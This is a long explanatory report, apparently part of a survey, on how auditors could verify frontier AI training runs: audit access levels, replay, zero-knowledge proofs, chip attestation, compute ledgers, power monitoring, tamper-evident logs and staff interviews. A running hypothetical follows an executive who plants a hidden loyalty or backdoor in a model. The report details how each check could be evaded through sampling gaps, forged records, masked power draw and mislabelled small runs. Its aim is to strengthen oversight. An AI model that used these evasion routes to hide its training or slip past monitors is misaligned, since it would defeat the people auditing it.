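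The framework's authors also list the sources a lab could open. The ones that bear on training include:

- checkpoint histories, and the links between related models
- descriptions of the architecture, settings and training procedure
- training data and the logs of each run
- records of computing jobs, compared with what the lab declared
- approval emails, request tickets and decision logs
- board minutes, incident reports and the results of earlier audits
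- organisation charts and signed statements by management

Auditors can also conduct interviews, attend meetings and follow a dataset through the whole process. Emails and tickets are especially useful because staff wrote them to get work done rather than to satisfy an auditor.

The list should also include labs' own monitoring reports. According to Mint Research, Anthropic disclosed that its screening for Claude Mythos Preview did not catch every problematic training environment before the model trained on it. An auditor could ask which environments these were and what staff did next.

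The AAL-2 interview list names staff from safety, security, policy and product, but not the researchers who run post-training, so an auditor checking training would have to ask to interview them. If a lab refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

Auditors also need to examine models other than the flagship product. A lab keeps many checkpoints, research models and versions for particular customers, and a clean result for one is weak evidence about the others.

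### Has anyone reached AAL-2?

When the framework launched, Fortune (2026) reported that AAL-1 resembled the outside evaluations labs already used. On the authors' timetable, AAL-2 should have been possible by the middle of 2026. As of early December, no published engagement appears to have reached AAL-2 or higher for training.

The nearest candidate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed data on training compute. All of that fits AAL-2. But the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and it was trying to estimate how much AI speeds up the company's research, which can be done without tracing any dataset to its approval. Anthropic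 also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could not follow much of the reasoning.

Other engagements in 2026 were further from AAL-2 or answered different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's investigation of the July incident at OpenAI came closer to examining training, but the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

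In August, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave that hid the questions from Google and the weights from the institute. This arrangement may help auditors gain access to secret material in future, but the pilot tested a finished model and did not examine how it was trained.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, could go further. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started receiving such access. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

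SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a serious problem for any claim to AAL-3, where auditors need the authority to examine whatever concerns them. A lab that can withdraw access can do so when the auditor asks about a dataset the lab doesn't want examined.

### One auditor, one training run

The imaginary lab from the earlier example declared that run 2 started from checkpoint P-31, used datasets A, B and C, and produced the released model at step 6,000. Suppose that an engineer, on the chief executive's orders, also added an undeclared dataset D, whose 3,000 examples teach the model to favour the executive. Ines, an invented auditor, has to find out whether the post-training run matched the lab's declaration.

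With AAL-1 access, she has a few weeks. She interviews the head of post-training and the manager who approves releases, and reads the signed declaration and the organisation chart. She puts the same questions to P-31 and the released model through an API and compares their answers. She might notice a difference if she asked about the chief executive, but she has no reason to. Her report could honestly state: "Management represents that run 2 followed the declared process. We found no sign otherwise, but did not examine the run's records."

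An AAL-2 audit gives Ines several months. She interviews the engineers who carried out the training run and examines samples of its logs, computing records and data. She compares the settings, dates and fingerprints with the declaration. Dataset D lengthened the run by less than 0.2%, too little to stand out in the computing records.

Ines's chance of finding dataset D depends on who draws the data sample. After filtering, datasets A and B contain about 1.59 million examples. If Ines picks 1,000 examples at random from everything in the run's supervised training, she has about an 85% chance of drawing at least one from dataset D. She could recognise it because its fingerprint would match nothing in the declared datasets. If the lab draws the sample from A and B, her chance is zero. In that case she could write: "The logs and data we sampled agree with the declaration. We did not establish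 that run 2 used nothing else."

At AAL-3, Ines has already worked at the lab for two years when run 2 begins. She can interview the engineer who added dataset D and read staff messages about the run. She opens all the data, code and logs, and checks the declaration against every file the run read. If someone has deleted dataset D from the logs, repeating the affected part of the training could expose the deletion, because the declared data would not reproduce the saved checkpoint.

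She finds the dataset and reports that the run was not the one declared. If there had been no dataset D, she could have written: "Run 2 used the declared data, code and settings, and we found no undisclosed run above the agreed size." That statement would not rule out a secret run below the size limit. Someone could use little computing power to retrain the model that wrote dataset B, and let it pass on the loyalty through data that the lab had declared.

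By AAL-4, Ines leads one of several teams that share no staff or tools. They compare signed reports from the chips with tamper-evident logs and the declaration. They also visit the data centre without warning and interview staff before anyone can prepare them. If everything matched, she could write: "Run 2 used only the declared data, code and settings, even allowing for attempts by management to deceive us." That statement would still be true if the chief executive had given dataset D a harmless name, got it approved and listed it in the declaration. Someone would have to work out what the dataset's examples teach the model to catch this.

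### Why a hostile leader is so hard to catch at first

Brundage and colleagues expect audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 to find mistakes, but think these audits are less likely to find intentional deception. At AAL-2, auditors explicitly assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That assumption fails if the chief executive plants a secret loyalty in a model, because the chief executive also directs the company's answers to the auditor.

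The executive can shape the evidence at both levels. He or she may sign the written representation or tell a subordinate to sign it, and can influence which runs the contract covers, which logs enter the sample and which employees are available for interviews. Ines could therefore do everything right and still report no discrepancy, even if one existed.

AAL-2 could still be a useful check on a rogue engineer, because managers will want to help the auditor. It might catch an executive too, if one of the people involved talks in an interview or the undeclared dataset turns up in a sample, but the auditor cannot promise that either will happen.

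AAL-3 reduces the executive's influence because the auditors decide what to examine, someone other than the lab pays them, and an oversight body receives their unredacted report. Even then, Brundage and colleagues would not expect a very sceptical party to rely on the result when the stakes are very high.

A customer who distrusts a lab's leaders could still strengthen an AAL-2 audit by requiring the auditor to choose the interviewees and draw the samples directly from the computing cluster's records. An executive who wanted to deceive the auditor would then have to tamper with those records as well.

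## Re-running or proving parts of a training run

Ines could expose a deleted dataset by repeating part of the training, because the declared data would not reproduce the lab's saved checkpoint. Training is a computation, so the same starting weights, data, code and settings should lead to the same result. Repeating it can therefore show whether the declared inputs produce the declared weights, while approval records can only show what staff agreed to do.

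Repeating a whole frontier run would cost about as much as the original, so researchers have looked for cheaper checks. An auditor can replay a sample of the run. Alternatively, the lab can supply a mathematical proof that it computed every step correctly, or train on chips that sign reports about the software they run.

### Replaying a segment

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed replay as a way to settle disputes over stolen models and to check training done on other people's computers. Their method follows from how training works. At each step, the computer measures the model's error on a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it:

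*Wᵢ* = *Wᵢ₋₁* − *η* ∇*L*(*Wᵢ₋₁*)

Here *Wᵢ* is the weights after step *i*, and *L* is the average error on the batch. The gradient, ∇*L*, is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and the learning rate *η* sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction.

The lab saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, their fingerprints and the settings. To check a segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint *Wₜ*, performs the same *k* updates, and compares the result *W′ₜ₊ₖ* with the lab's next checkpoint. The segment passes if

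*d*(*W′ₜ₊ₖ*, *Wₜ₊ₖ*) ≤ *δ*

where *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights and *δ* is the tolerance.

The auditor needs a tolerance because computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right and gets 1.00, because each small number disappears in the rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips split them differently.

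These tiny differences grow over a training run. Jia and colleagues measured the error on a small image classifier as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. It was about 0.1% when they replayed single steps, but about 96% when they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches, effectively producing a different model. An auditor therefore has to replay short segments from saved checkpoints, with a tolerance larger than the rounding noise but much smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

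The amount of computing an audit needs depends on how much of the training the auditor replays. In the image test, one pass through the data took 390 steps, so replaying a single 39-step segment per pass would take a tenth of the computing used in the original training.

Storage is a bigger problem, because a checkpoint for replay must hold the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data as well as the weights. At the precision used in one recent run, this takes about ten bytes per weight, compared with two for the weights alone, or 10,000 terabytes for 1,000 checkpoints of a trillion-weight model. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed by fingerprinting all the checkpoints from one pass through the data and keeping only the segments that the verifier then selects. For this to work at a lab, someone outside it would have to select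 the segments during training.

The auditor also has to check the weights that the run started from. Jia and colleagues accept either random weights that pass a statistical test or a trained checkpoint that comes with its own proof. Post-training starts from a trained checkpoint, so even a perfect replay of it proves little about the final model if nobody has checked the pretraining.

### What a random sample can catch

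Suppose a lab divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies its records for 10 of them. The auditor replays 100 segments at random, and a replay always exposes a false record. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(990, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 65%

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* segments from *n*. If the lab falsified only one segment, the chance is 10%.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Auditor replays 10 | Auditor replays 100 | Auditor replays 500 |
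|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As with approval records, sampling catches widespread shortcuts much more reliably than a single deliberate act. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit* that a corrupted checkpoint doesn't make later steps wrong. Once poisoned data has changed the weights, every later segment starts from those weights and replays correctly. The 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in Anthropic's experiments could fit into one segment, and an auditor who replayed a tenth of the run would miss that segment nine times out of ten.

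ReplayAudit, a system for checking fine-tuning done by an outside provider, tries to improve the odds of selecting a bad step by sampling unusual steps more heavily. It ranks steps by how sharply the error changed and how far the weights moved. In two tests, the provider had secretly quadrupled the learning rate at some steps. Compared with uniform random sampling, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% for the same 90% chance of selecting a bad step. When the provider had secretly skipped updates instead, the bad steps did not stand out, and the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling. Xia and colleagues chose the sample sizes knowing where the bad steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

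In another trial, they planted three false records in a 100-step run and had a verifier check ten random steps. The verifier rejected the eighth of these, where the provider had misreported the size of an update. By then it had replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds, while the whole run had taken 363 seconds. Checking even one step can be slow because the verifier has to replay every step since the last checkpoint.

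A short fine-tuning stage may take little enough compute for an auditor to replay it in full. The auditor would then avoid the risk of missing something by checking only a sample, at the stage where a few thousand examples can do the most damage.

### Forged records

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a training record would take at least as much work as training the model. Later researchers found ways to forge passing records with less work, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). Forgers could exploit the verifier's tolerance by keeping their errors within it. The original verifier also mainly checked the largest updates, which a lab could predict. ReplayAudit requires the provider to seal its records before anyone draws the random sample, so the provider can't alter the segments the auditor will check.

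The argument about cost also assumes the wrong opponent for a lab audit. A thief who wants credit for a stolen model gains little from a forgery that costs more than training, but a chief executive who wants to hide a loyalty trained into a model might gladly pay that much. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore set a stricter goal, proof of training data, which requires a protocol to defeat any computationally feasible forgery, even one that costs more than the original run. They describe their methods as heuristics that don't yet guarantee this.

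In their protocol, the lab gives the auditor a transcript containing the training data, code, settings and checkpoints. The lab may not freely choose the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. It has to calculate the seed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*dₙ*) ∘ *r*)

*H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the training examples, and ∘ means joining the results end to end. The lab picks the random number *r* so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one example produces a completely different seed, and therefore a different data order. This makes it very hard for a lab to train on one dataset and later invent another that fits the same checkpoints.

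The auditor then tests whether the model remembers the declared data. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen examples − error on *d*

A high value means the model predicts *d* better than it predicts comparable text it was not trained on. In the experiments, memorisation peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on an example, then faded. If a lab says it used certain examples in segment 12, the auditor can check whether the checkpoint at the end of that segment predicts them much better than the previous checkpoint does.

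Testing 1% of the examples was enough to expose several kinds of false transcript, and the new checks would use about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The effect also appeared in models with up to a billion weights and was clearer in larger models, though it seemed weaker near the end of training.

The memorisation test helps catch a lab that claims to have trained on data it left out, such as examples of refusing dangerous requests. It can't find data the lab used but didn't declare, because the auditor has no copy of it to test. In Ines's case, the test would show memorisation of the declared datasets A, B and C but would not detect dataset D.

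Choi and colleagues use replay to find added data. When they added 5% of data from a different source to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, so the auditor knew where to look. Dataset D made up a much smaller share of its run, less than 0.2%. They acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

### Replay without a tolerance

If honest replays matched to the last digit, the auditor could drop the tolerance and investigate any difference. Rounding still prevents this in some designs. *OVIG* (2026), which has a committee repeat intervals of training, notes that an honest provider and an honest committee may get slightly different results.

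*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a solution to this problem. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final model needs and rounds the result after each layer, which removes most differences between chips. Occasionally a number lies so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds it up and another down. The trainer logs its rounding decisions in such cases, and the auditor copies them.

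The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's repeat took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 logged decisions per step, out of a very large number.

Exact replay also makes disputes easier to settle. The lab and the auditor each keep fingerprints of their checkpoints. If the final fingerprints differ, they compare the ones from halfway through, then keep halving the remaining interval. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the first segment where their results diverge. A judge then has to repeat only that segment to find out who is wrong, which also protects the lab from a false accusation. But the auditor has to repeat the entire run first.

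A dishonest trainer could use its rounding decisions to influence the model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could only select among very similar models, all trained on the declared data, and could not insert a backdoor of its choice. They leave a full analysis of this risk to future work.

Two systems from late 2026 extend exact replay to larger models. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) from the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every supported machine, so NVIDIA chips, ordinary processors and Apple computers get identical results. The team published the data, the code and a checkpoint from every 100 steps, so anyone can check any step of pretraining.

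For most of the run, each step took about 28 seconds on 48 NVIDIA H100 chips. A single H100 would need roughly 22 minutes per step, and the run had 80,957 steps. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. This would leave no unchecked segment for an attacker to use, but it depends on publishing everything, which a frontier lab is unlikely to do.

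ReplayAudit works on larger models but trains far fewer weights. It uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly. Their 14-billion-weight model appears to be among the largest in any published test of exact replay. The auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software as the provider.

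Making the chips calculate repeatably added 9% to 11% to the time per step in the longer runs on 7- and 8-billion-weight models. In a separate benchmark at 7 billion weights, the total overhead ranged from 13% for short texts to 50% for longer ones. Keeping the records accounted for less than 1%. This overhead looks bearable for a lab, but the test at 14 billion weights lasted only 300 steps, and the same overhead may not apply to a run on tens of thousands of chips.

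### The gap in reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol because the lab can't fingerprint the model's attempts in advance. The later systems don't fill this gap, since OPEN-1B covers only pretraining and ReplayAudit's main experiments used fine-tuning on a fixed set of written instructions and answers. The published results therefore provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, a stage of training where someone could tamper with a grader.

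In principle, an auditor could replay reinforcement learning, but the lab would have to keep every attempt the model made, the random numbers used to generate it, its score and the checkpoint that produced it. The auditor could then regenerate some attempts, run the declared grader on them again, and recompute the update to the weights. If the lab had secretly used a different grader, the new scores would probably not match the saved ones.

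Attempts that involve the outside world are harder to repeat. An agent may have read a web page that has since changed, or used a program whose response depended on the time of day. The auditor would have to accept the lab's recording of what the agent saw, so someone who could alter those recordings could feed the model false information without causing a mismatch.

### Proving the run without showing the data

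Replay requires the auditor to see the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the lab prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The lab first publishes commitments, which work like fingerprints and tie the lab to one dataset and one model without disclosing either. It then proves that running the declared training algorithm on the committed dataset produced the committed model.

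Such a proof covers every step, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a sample that might miss a bad step. If someone had added even one undeclared example, the lab could not produce a valid proof for the declared dataset.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind called Kaizen, tested on an image model with 10 million weights. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasted. Generating the proof took 22 minutes for each update on a batch of 16, so a run of 10,000 updates would take about 153 days. Srivastava and colleagues compared this with their own replay method, which took about 6 seconds per update for training and auditing together on a similar image model.

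The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains why proofs of training lag behind proofs that a model produced a given answer. Training takes far longer, often involves random choices, and carries information from each step to the next.

Newer methods are faster but have limits. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that the zkDL system needs less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for language models, but the method trains only small LoRA additions. It also replaces some of the usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

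In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove how well a finished model performs on questions that the auditor chooses after the lab has committed to the weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. This kind of proof could stop a lab from answering an auditor's questions with a different model, but it doesn't show how the lab trained the one it committed to. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical, with current techniques, to prove every training update of a large language model.

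Zero-knowledge proofs also require the lab to disclose its training procedure, because the verifier has to know which algorithm the proof is about. The data stay hidden, but many labs would regard the procedure as a trade secret. On the other hand, a lab that has committed to its data can answer later questions about them with further proofs. For example, an auditor could ask how many examples mention the chief executive and get a verifiable number without reading any of them.

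### What the chip can vouch for

Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Hardware attestation is how such a chip reports what it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the protected software starts, the chip computes the software's fingerprint and signs a report with the key. The auditor supplies a fresh random number to include in the report, so that the lab can't reuse an old report, and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

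A valid report shows that a genuine chip from that manufacturer loaded software with a particular fingerprint. Somebody still has to read the code to judge whether the software is any good. The report also doesn't automatically identify the training data, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* warns that protected hardware alone cannot settle disputes about which data a developer used. To link the report to the data, the training program would have to fingerprint every file it read and include the fingerprints in what the chip signs.

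The auditor also has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip well and kept its keys secret. At a frontier lab, the people under suspicion may control the building where the chips are. A lab with tens of thousands of chips has that many keys to protect. Srivastava and colleagues note that an attacker who extracts the key from even one processor can sign false reports, so the client loses all security guarantees.

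Protected hardware can cover a whole run without anyone repeating it. It slows training down, although only slightly in Atlas's small tests. An auditor could depend less on the hardware's manufacturer by also replaying a random sample of the run on other machines. Xia and colleagues describe an existing system, AFTUNE, that combines protected hardware with sampled replay.

### When the declared data are poisoned

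If dataset D were declared under a harmless name, it could get past even an AAL-4 audit, and it would also get past a perfect proof of run 2. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of poisoning from what ReplayAudit is meant to catch.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) make the same point about proofs of training in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. A biased input gives a biased model even when the developer runs the algorithm correctly. They count the random seed as an input, since a developer who can choose it can bias the result. Choi and colleagues' seed formula restricts that choice but still lets the lab try different values of *r*, so an auditor would want to see every attempt.

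Tan, Gascón and colleagues propose proving that the finished model is close to the best possible fit to its training data, regardless of how it was trained. Their method works for convex problems, where any locally best solution is also the best overall, but training a large language model is not a convex problem. Even if the method extended to such models, a poisoned model could still pass, because it could be the best fit to poisoned data.

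A proof would nevertheless make the search for poisoned data more reliable, because the auditor would know that the files were the ones used to train the model and not an edited copy. The auditor would still have to work out what the model learned from those files.

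## Finding training that was left out of the declaration

A lab can prove every step of a declared training run and still have trained another model without declaring it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggests that companies publish fingerprints of their training records, but concedes that this wouldn't prove they hadn't also trained undisclosed models. To rule that out, an auditor has to know what the lab's chips were used for the rest of the time.

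Much of the later research builds on Shavit's paper, which describes how governments could enforce rules on very large training runs. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip would fingerprint the piece of a model in the chip's memory. The developer would have to match every fingerprint to a recorded run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for unexplained fingerprints. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

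In compute accounting, the auditor adds up the computing that declared work used and compares it with what the lab's chips could have supplied. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that if the verified workloads account for the data centres' full capacity, the developer has shown that no capacity was left for a forbidden run.

### Building the ledger

The auditor starts with an inventory of every chip the lab owns or rents, and checks it by reading purchase records and visiting the data centres. Rented chips are easy to miss, but the companies that rent them out keep their own records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research finding that these records already cover the core indicators needed for monitoring. The inventory still won't include chips that a friendly company rents on an executive's behalf.

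Next, the auditor collects readings from power meters and the records of the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting meters on the units that distribute electricity to the servers, and protecting them with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. The auditor can then check each set of records against the other. If someone starts a job without going through the scheduler, chips listed as idle in the scheduler's records will draw too much power.

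The auditor then assigns chip-hours to each declared job, which is the hardest step. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe uses this formula:

chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and it can range from below 1% to about 90%. A run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second should take 6.94 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 6.78 million at 41%, so an error of one percentage point shifts the result by about 169,000 chip-hours.

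Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cautious auditor would assume that the lab works very efficiently and ask it to explain every extra hour, but an honest lab with slow software might be unable to do so.

Finally, the auditor examines whatever remains. The table shows a ledger for the imaginary lab from the earlier examples. Over 90 days, the lab's 20,000 chips supply 20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours.

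| Use | Chip-hours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 25.9 million | Job records, replayed segments |
| Post-training, including run 2 | 5.2 million | Job records, replayed segments |
| Serving customers and generating data | 7.3 million | Request logs, power readings |
| Experiments | 2.6 million | Job records, engineers' notes |
| Idle or under repair | 1.8 million | Power readings, repair tickets |
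| Unexplained | 0.4 million | None |

### A run too small for the ledger

Suppose an engineer at this lab secretly retrains N-3, the model that wrote dataset B, so that it passes a loyalty on through its data. The job takes 512 chips for 48 hours, or 24,576 chip-hours, 0.06% of the total. If the ledger is accurate to 1%, its margin of error is 432,000 chip-hours, enough for 17 such runs. By Shavit's figures, that would also be enough to train a model the size of GPT-3 almost five times, if the chips ran at their theoretical peak.

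The engineer could also label the run a failed experiment instead of leaving it in the unexplained row, and it would then go unnoticed among the 2.6 million declared hours.

Small runs matter because changing a model's loyalties takes much less training than building the model. Lamerton and Roger trained a narrow loyalty into a model with about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In the same set-up, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger took fewer than 1,000 examples. Their largest model had 32 billion weights, so the experiment doesn't show how many chip-hours it would take to change a frontier model's loyalties.

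These methods were designed to detect large training runs. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and Shavit says that the monitoring scheme doesn't apply to small-scale training. Compute accounting could expose a secret pretraining run that used a tenth of the cluster, but the hidden retraining of N-3 uses far less compute than the method's margin of error.

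Shavit's random fingerprints could in principle reveal smaller runs than a ledger can. If each chip saved one fingerprint every ten days on average, about 93 of the 512 chips would save one during the 48 hours. An auditor who inspected a random 500 of the cluster's 20,000 chips would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 93. But the lab would have to keep records that explain every fingerprint, including those from trivial experiments, and the chips would need suitable firmware. Many of the chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features.

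### What a power meter can reveal

An auditor who controls the power meters doesn't have to trust the lab's software, but total energy is a poor guide to how much computing took place. Some numbers take less energy to multiply than others, so an operator can run the declared work on numbers that take less energy and use the savings for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this method on NVIDIA A100 chips and found that it concealed work equal to as much as 41% of a chip's capacity.

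The limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% only if the auditor could repeat the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and make several assumptions about the hidden work. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the clock speed. In the imaginary cluster, 5.9% of the chip-hours would be 2.5 million, about 100 times what the secret run used. However, the researchers measured single chips and give no limit for a whole facility.

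The rhythm of the power draw is more revealing. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of large runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. An operator could partly hide the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step, but in small-scale tests this increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

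This method would help catch a large training run in a data centre that was supposed to serve customers. But a frontier lab trains models openly all the time, and the method cannot show which run a signal comes from or how large that run is. The simulated data centre had eight small background training and fine-tuning runs, each using 1.25% of the AI workload's peak power, which the researchers treated as normal. The secret retraining of N-3, on 2.6% of the lab's chips, would look much like one of them.

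### Logs with a copy outside the lab

Since measurements of computing are too coarse, the auditor needs records of individual events, such as a job starting or a file changing. Those records are useful only if the people under suspicion can't rewrite them. A hash chain makes rewriting detectable by including the fingerprint of each entry in the next one:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ∘ *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the new entry and *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint. *H* and ∘ again mean hashing and joining. Deleting the entry for the N-3 job changes every later fingerprint.

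If the lab sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider every hour, it can't recalculate the whole chain unnoticed. The fingerprint is only 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the entries, but the outsider can later check whether the log still produces it. The lab can then secretly rewrite only the events logged since the last delivery.

The chain exposes deletions and changes, but not an event that nobody recorded. The software that writes the entries therefore has to record events faithfully, and whoever keeps the outside copy has to be honest. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and write-once storage, but considered this area of security significantly underdeveloped in 2026.

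*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to depend less on the lab's software. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would fingerprint all the traffic and send the fingerprints to an outside verifier, who would record when each one arrived. The lab would store the traffic and produce any item the verifier later requested, inside a facility that protects the lab's secrets. A verifier making 3,200 random requests would have a 96% chance of catching a lab that had misreported 0.1% of the items, but only about a 0.3% chance if the lab had misreported one item in a million.

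Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, though they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The device would also monitor only data that enters or leaves the data centre, so it would detect nothing suspicious if N-3 and its data never left the building.

### Tracing the released model back to its first weights

A secret training run can affect customers only if something it produced reaches the model they use. The auditor can therefore work backwards from the released model without examining most of the lab's computing. The linked fingerprints in the declaration must form an unbroken chain from the base model to the model on the servers.

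The chain must start from weights the auditor can verify, because a lab could otherwise present secretly trained weights as the starting point. Shavit proposes that developers generate the initial weights from a short seed with a known random number generator, so that anyone can regenerate them. For the end of the chain, Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the model on the servers matches its approved fingerprint, ideally through the hardware itself. Such a chain would reveal whether a lab swapped in a different model between two declared runs, but the auditor would still need replay or a proof to find a change made during a run.

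To catch the altered N-3, the chain has to include every model that wrote training data or graded answers. The generation logs for dataset B would then have to record the fingerprint of the N-3 that produced it, and that fingerprint would have no declared origin. An engineer who controls the fingerprinting software could defeat this check by recording the approved N-3 while running the altered one. Part of such a chain is public for OPEN-1B, though only for pretraining.

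### Alerts on new runs

If the scheduler notified the auditor whenever a job started, the auditor could ask about the N-3 run while the engineer was still at work. It would be better to report any job that loads an important model's weights and saves altered ones, even if it uses only a few chips, than to select jobs by size.

Such alerts catch people who use the normal system, unless its administrators are helping to hide the training. They also miss work that starts another way, such as the commands AI agents ran on OpenAI's research computers in July 2026.

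A sensor on each chip could catch some of what the scheduler misses. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a probe clamped to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip. A detector fitted to recordings of permitted work (running a model or sitting idle) flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

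This is a laboratory test on a single chip with a small model, and the detector would be useful only in the part of a cluster that isn't supposed to train anything. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour, so the auditor would have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

The lab must also behave honestly while the auditor records the permitted work, because those recordings set the detector's alarm threshold. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings. The detector then missed all the training in a run that shared the chip with permitted work, but it still flagged ordinary training more than 99% of the time. It would therefore have seemed to be working in a routine check with ordinary training.

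### Asking the people who know

Staff may know about a run that left no usable record. The auditor can show each engineer the part of the declaration that covers their work and ask whether anything is missing. The person who manages the cluster might remember that 512 chips were unavailable one weekend, without knowing why. Outside evaluators already interview lab employees, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026, though not to look for undeclared training.

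Interviews work only if someone who knows about the undeclared training is willing to talk. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. The secret retraining of N-3 might involve only one engineer and a few AI agents, leaving far fewer potential witnesses.

An employee who wants to report something also has to reach the auditor unnoticed. Baker and colleagues warn that the lab may be watching staff or have compromised their computers. They suggest that the lab regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls, with visits of equal length so that nobody can tell who had more to say. The lab might leave out the employees who know most, so the verifier would check the list of visitors against publications and social media, and test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require.

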